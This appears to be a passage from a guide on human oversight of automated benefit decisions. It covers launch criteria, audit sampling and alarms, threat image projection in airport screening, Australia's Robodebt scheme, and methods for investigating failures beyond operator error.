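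### Launch criteria for the benefit office

The office should write down its criteria before the test starts. Otherwise, a manager who wants to launch can look through the results for a favourable comparison, such as one limited to the claims on which caseworkers used the new screen as intended.

Suppose the office plans to use the older software and have caseworkers review the 2,000 low-confidence claims. It considers wrongly refusing rent support its most serious error, because a family could lose its home. Caseworkers would not normally see refusals made with high confidence, so the office requires a caseworker to review every proposed refusal of rent support, whatever its score. If this adds 200 claims a month, the earlier staffing formula gives 3.6 reviewers, so the office needs four.

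| Measure | The office launches only if | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error | At most 46 of 1,200 randomly chosen final decisions are wrong | The 95% interval then lies below 5%, the error rate of the software alone |
| Catch rate for wrongful refusals of rent support | Caseworkers miss at most 5 of 50 seeded errors | This result would be unlikely if the true catch rate were 80% or lower |
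| Catch rate on low-confidence claims | Caseworkers catch at least 51 of 92 seeded errors | The interval then lies above 45%, at which review still leaves fewer errors than the software alone |
| False override rate | The interval lies below 5%, based on at least 1,100 correct outputs | Caseworkers would otherwise spoil more than 80 correct outputs a month |
| Time per case | Reviews average ten minutes or less, and the queue does not grow in the pilot's last four weeks | Four reviewers cannot sustain longer reviews |
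| Results by group of claimants | For each group named beforehand, the interval for the error rate lies below 7% | This is twice the expected overall rate |

These limits are examples, and a stricter limit needs a larger sample. If about 3.5% of final decisions are wrong, as expected, the arrangement has roughly a four-in-five chance of passing the first test. An office that considers that chance too low should examine more claims rather than relax the limit after seeing the result.

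Each group of claimants needs its own sample. If self-employed people make up 5% of claimants, a random sample of 1,200 contains about 60 of them. Two errors among those 60 would be compatible with a true error rate from below 1% to above 11%. The office should examine about 400 claims from each group it has named. It should also count wrong refusals separately from wrong payments, because a group can have an average error rate and still receive most of the wrong refusals.

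The office launches only if the test meets every criterion. A low joint error rate cannot make up for missed refusals of rent support, and an inconclusive result counts as a failure until more data settle it. After a failure, the office fixes the cause and tests again on new claims, since caseworkers may remember the old ones. It can limit the launch to certain types of claim only if it specified those types in advance.

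Even if every number is good, the office should not launch if it has no legal basis for the decisions that nobody reviews, if it has fewer than four reviewers in post, or if a drill shows that claims have nowhere to go when someone stops the software. It should also wait if the provider has replaced the software version since the test, or if the office has changed the screen or the threshold. The caseworkers' catch rate applies only to the arrangement they tested, so the office has to repeat at least the simulation after any of these changes.

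## Monitoring oversight in use and investigating failures

A benefit office that has passed its launch tests knows how well its caseworkers corrected the software's errors during those few weeks. The claims, rules, software and caseworkers' habits can all change afterwards, so the office has to keep measuring. But the measures that take the least effort to collect are easy to misread.

### What to record, and how it misleads

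For every claim, the office should store the software's version, its output and confidence score, the data and rules it used, and the final decision. For reviewed claims, it should also record the caseworker's name, the documents she opened, the time she took and her reason for any override. The same record should include complaints and appeals, so that someone can trace a bad result to its cause.

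The override rate is simple to calculate, but a low rate can mean either that the system is accurate or that reviewers are inattentive. In the office's 2,000 low-confidence claims, caseworkers override about 13% of outputs. That rate could fall to about 7% if the software improved and the share of wrong outputs dropped from 17% to 7%, while caseworkers still caught 60% of the errors and wrongly changed 3% of the correct outputs. There would then be about 112 wrong final decisions. The rate could also fall to about 7% with the same software if caseworkers caught only 30% of the errors and wrongly changed 2% of the correct outputs, but there would then be about 271 wrong final decisions.

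Checking the outputs that caseworkers accepted is far more informative than checking their overrides. About 3% of the accepted outputs are wrong in the first case and 13% in the second, so having someone decide even 100 of them from scratch would usually reveal the difference. Checking the overrides would make the careless caseworkers in the second case look better, because they still correct the obvious errors. About 75% of their overrides are right, compared with about 60% in the first case.

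Review times are useful if the office compares them with how long the documents take to read. But an experienced caseworker can confirm in a minute that a payslip is missing, and a file that stays open for half an hour may only mean that the caseworker took a break. A fall in the average review time is more worrying if the mix of claims has not changed and more of the accepted outputs turn out to be wrong.

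Appeals provide an independent check on decisions, but only for people who appeal, and nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received. If 30% of wrongly refused claimants appeal and a charity's help raises that to 45%, successful appeals can rise by half with no change in the office's work. Appeals also take time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), a report on four Australian agencies, gives a median of 16 weeks for a tribunal to resolve cases about Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. The Ombudsman recommends that agencies report settlements and withdrawals to senior executives every quarter, along with the share of decisions the tribunal overturns. Without the figures on settlements and withdrawals, an agency that settles every appeal it expects to lose would appear to make few mistakes.

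Comparing reviewers' override rates is useful if the office assigns claims at random. If four caseworkers review 500 low-confidence claims each, chance alone will usually keep each one between about 49 and 78 overrides. A caseworker with 30 is probably missing errors, unless her colleagues are overriding too much. Similar rates don't show that every reviewer is doing well, since the good and bad bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode at similar rates.

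### Auditing the claims nobody reviews

Of these measures, only appeals cover the 8,000 high-confidence claims that the software decides alone. To find errors in those claims, the office has to draw a random sample and have staff decide the sampled claims again without seeing the software's output.

At an error rate of 2%, a monthly sample of 400 should contain about 8 errors. The number varies by chance and approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of finding at least a errors is

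P(X ≥ a) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) · λ^i / i!, summed from i = 0 to a − 1

where λ is the expected number. If the office sets its alarm at 14 errors, the alarm sounds falsely in about 3% of months. If the error rate doubles to 4%, λ becomes 16 and the alarm sounds in about 73% of months. The office can detect smaller increases by taking a larger sample or adding several months together.

| Claims in the sample | Alarm at | False alarms at 2% | Detects a rise to 3% | Detects a rise to 4% |
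|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (one month) | 14 errors | 3% | 32% | 73% |
| 800 (a larger sample or two months) | 25 errors | 2% | 45% | 91% |
| 1,200 (three months) | 34 errors | 3% | 65% | 99% |

The figures for pooled months assume that the higher rate lasted for the whole period. If the rate doubles at the start of the third month, the three-month total will trigger the alarm only about 38% of the time, because it includes two normal months. The office should therefore keep the monthly alarm for sudden faults and use the pooled total for slow drift, although using both will produce more false alarms.

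Staff should also read the errors they find, because a pattern can be obvious before the number of errors is unusual. Suppose an update makes the software wrongly decide all 100 of a month's claims involving foreign pensions, with high confidence. The sample would contain about five of these claims on average, and the alarm would go off only slightly more than 40% of the time. But about 88% of samples would contain at least three, and three errors with the same cause are enough reason to check the other foreign pension claims.

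The audit takes about 220 hours a month, nearly all the time two reviewers have, if one caseworker spends 30 minutes on each of 400 claims and a second decides only those where the first disagrees with the software. An office without that much staff time could draw more of its sample from proposed refusals, where errors do the most harm, but it would then have to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

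### Fictitious threats in baggage screening

Airports cannot measure how often their screeners miss bombs by counting real ones, so many use threat image projection (TIP), which adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of real passengers' bags. The software typically adds these images to 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener suspects a threat, she presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the software added it. If it did, she checks the X-ray again without the added image. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

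Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether the results measure a screener's ability. They analysed 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Their first question was how much of the variation in screeners' scores came from real differences between them, and how much from luck in which images each one saw. The share due to real differences is called reliability. In the earlier part of the study, about 100 images per screener produced a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has a reliability of

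k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r]

so 200 images would give about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the results have consequences for individuals, and reaching that took 214 images on average over the four years. By the end it took 324, because most screeners were finding over 90% of the threats and their scores hardly differed. They may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images.

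TIP scores predicted how well screeners detected real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items, and those with higher TIP scores found more. However, screeners detected a larger share of the projected threats than of the real objects. In an earlier study at an international airport, screeners judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic. A TIP score can therefore rank screeners or show a change over time, but it overstates the share of real threats they find.

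The benefit office could keep planting errors as it did before launch. If they make up 3% of the 2,200 claims that its four caseworkers review each month, the office plants 66 a month, or about 16 per caseworker. After three months it can estimate the group's catch rate to within about seven percentage points. It would need six months to reach 100 errors per caseworker and more than a year to reach 214, so it should use the results to improve training and screens long before it uses them to judge individuals. The office should also replace the planted errors regularly. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library representative of the threats screeners have to find.

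Other features of TIP transfer less well. TIP is partly meant to counteract the low-prevalence effect, but 17% of the low-confidence outputs are already wrong, so errors there are not rare. Planted errors would help more in the high-confidence audit, where staff find only one error per 50 claims. Immediate feedback is also risky, because screeners who learn that a bag contains no projected threat may assume it is safe. A caseworker might similarly drop a justified suspicion after learning that the claim is not a test.

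### Suspending a system and reopening past decisions

An office needs to decide in advance what will make it stop the software, because a manager with a growing queue can easily find a reason to wait another month. The audit alarm should not stop the software automatically, since an alarm that sounds falsely in 3% of months has about a one-in-three chance of doing so at least once a year. A second sample, which is needed only for the audit alarm, makes false suspensions rarer. If the office pauses the software only when the two samples together contain at least 25 errors, it pauses without cause in about 1% of months and still catches a doubling of the error rate about 71% of the time.

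| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A court or tribunal rules that the method is unlawful | Stop all refusals and debts that rely on the method the same day, until an appeal or a new law settles the question |
| The software refuses rent support without the required review | Stop all refusal letters until someone has repaired the routing |
| A reviewer finds the same fault in three claims | Pause automatic decisions on that type of claim |
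| The monthly audit finds 14 or more errors | Check another 400 claims within a week, and pause automatic decisions if the total reaches 25 |

The office also has to plan what replaces the software. Deciding all 8,000 high-confidence claims by hand would take 4,000 hours a month, the time of about 33 caseworkers. If one in ten of these outputs is a refusal, the office could let the approvals go through and have people decide only the 800 refusals, which would take 400 hours. Some wrong payments would continue, but the office may be able to recover them. Returning to an earlier version of the software is even less work and can help if an update caused the fault, but not if the method itself is unlawful.

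A pause protects only future claimants. If the error rate doubles, the monthly alarm takes 1.4 months on average to sound, and by then the software has made about 220 extra wrong decisions among 11,000 claims. Deciding all 11,000 claims again would take 5,500 hours. If the office can tell from its records that the fault affected only 500 claims with a certain kind of contract, it would take 250. The office should review decisions back to the day the fault began and contact the people affected without waiting for them to appeal. It must therefore keep records for as long as a decision can still do harm, which may be much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum.

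### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials received warnings but no rule obliged them to stop. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how the scheme began and why it lasted. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

When a recipient's tax records did not match the income they had declared each fortnight, and they did not explain the difference, the software averaged the income in the tax records over the period of employment, which could be a whole year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and received benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden income while she was out of work. The law based entitlement on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Government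 lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging.

Before Robodebt, a difference between the records was only a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Robodebt was initially meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments with minimal staff involvement. The department left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

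Recipients now had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes for periods five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. People who had moved might never receive the letter, and the software could add a 10% penalty to the debt of anyone who did not reply.

By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism. The department paused it in January 2017 to fix practical problems, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. The Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during its investigation.

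Also in 2017, a tribunal ruled that debts based on averaging were not legally enforceable. The department did not follow or appeal this and similar rulings, and The Canberra Times reports that an appeal would have made the cases public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read one of the key rulings. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law.

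By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, and reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. The government also cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging and undertook to repay what it had collected. Reversing the decisions as a group spared people having to prove their cases one by one.

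The results of the 2015 pilots were a reason not to launch the scheme. Only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could expect to base most debts on averages that nobody had confirmed. A manager who counted a lack of response as agreement would have seen few disputes and thought the scheme was accurate.

The first tribunal ruling against averaging should have led the department to suspend the scheme. Complaints were a weaker signal because any large debt collection programme produces them, including from people who owe the money. The ruling concerned the method, so it gave the department reason to doubt every averaged debt without counting errors. Even if the department believed that the tribunal was wrong and that the ruling settled only one person's case, it should have appealed and stopped raising averaged debts in the meantime. A pause would have delayed the collection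 of some real debts, but that was less harmful than taking money from people who owed nothing. The department could have judged this at the time, since the inquiry found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the beginning of 2017, a finding the Australian Government cites in its response.

### Investigating more than operator error

The psychologist James Reason argued that investigators should look beyond the person closest to a failure. In his model, an organisation has several layers of defence, each with gaps, and an accident happens when the gaps line up. Some gaps are "active failures" by people close to the event, such as a caseworker wrongly approving the refusal of a family's rent support. The caseworker's error is the easiest cause to find. Other gaps are "latent conditions" that designers and managers created earlier, such as an outdated income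 limit in the software or a queue that left no time to telephone the applicant's employer. If an investigation stops at the caseworker, these conditions remain and can lead the next caseworker to make the same error.

Robodebt also passed through several layers, including legal advice, Cabinet, internal review, the tribunal and the Ombudsman. But the department's own conduct helped create the gaps in them. Officials left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal, one of them misled the Ombudsman, and the department's failure to appeal kept the rulings out of public view. Adding another layer does little good if the people it is meant to check control the information it receives.

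Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. In her view, anyone who controls a process needs a goal, a way to act, an accurate picture of the process, and feedback to keep that picture up to date. An investigator starts with the safety rule that should have held, then asks who or what should have enforced it at each level, from the software to the government. They also ask what the people involved knew and why their actions made sense to them.

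Robodebt should have required evidence of what a person earned in each fortnight before deciding that they owed a debt, but the department treated silence as evidence. It also lacked feedback. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2024 report quotes the Royal Commission as saying that there was no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or raising significant cases with senior officers. The Royal Commission recommended setting one up, along with a body to audit automated decisions across government. Disciplining careless officials would not have fixed the lack of feedback. Leveson's method takes a lot of work, however, and it does not determine how much blame anyone deserves.

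The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how, when an investigation stops too early, the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After the Tempe crash, for example, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A caseworker who has to sign a file every 86 seconds is in that position, and her signature makes it easier for the office to blame her.

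### Negligence or an impossible role

But individuals can also be at fault, and an investigation that finds only systemic causes can excuse people who deserve blame. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show. After Robodebt, the Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people, cleared four, and found that the other two, both senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while that department helped prepare the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. Both officials were found to have deceived others, which is worse than negligence, but the findings show that investigators can assess what each person knew and did without blaming everyone involved.

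For a reviewer, a useful starting point is the substitution test, which Reason adopted from Neil Johnston. The test is whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same in the same situation. To run it, the office can place a copy of the file in the ordinary work of several colleagues, with the same screen and the same amount of time, without telling them how the case ended. It then gives the file to other colleagues who have as much time and as many documents as they want.

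| Colleagues under normal conditions | Colleagues with ample time and documents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most catch the error | Most catch it | Something particular to this reviewer, such as negligence, illness or poor training |
| Most miss it | Most catch it | Workload, screen design or habits that managers tolerated |
| Most miss it | Most miss it | Nobody in this role can reliably catch this kind of error |

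The second group matters because bad habits can spread through an office. If everyone approves files without reading them, an investigator who applies only the normal-conditions test would excuse them all, including those who had time to read.

A single mistake is never enough to establish negligence, because caseworkers who meet the office's standard still miss two errors in five. If a caseworker catches only 15 of 50 comparable errors where her colleagues would catch 30, the chance of a result this low through bad luck alone is less than one in 10,000. The office still has to establish that she knew what to check, had the time and documents to check it, and could have asked for help. If it establishes all three and finds from its records that she approved refusals without opening a single payslip, it can reasonably hold her responsible.

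The same test applies to managers. If an audit finds 30 errors when 8 were expected, and a manager with the power to pause the software lets it run for another month, investigators should ask whether other managers with the same report would have paused it.
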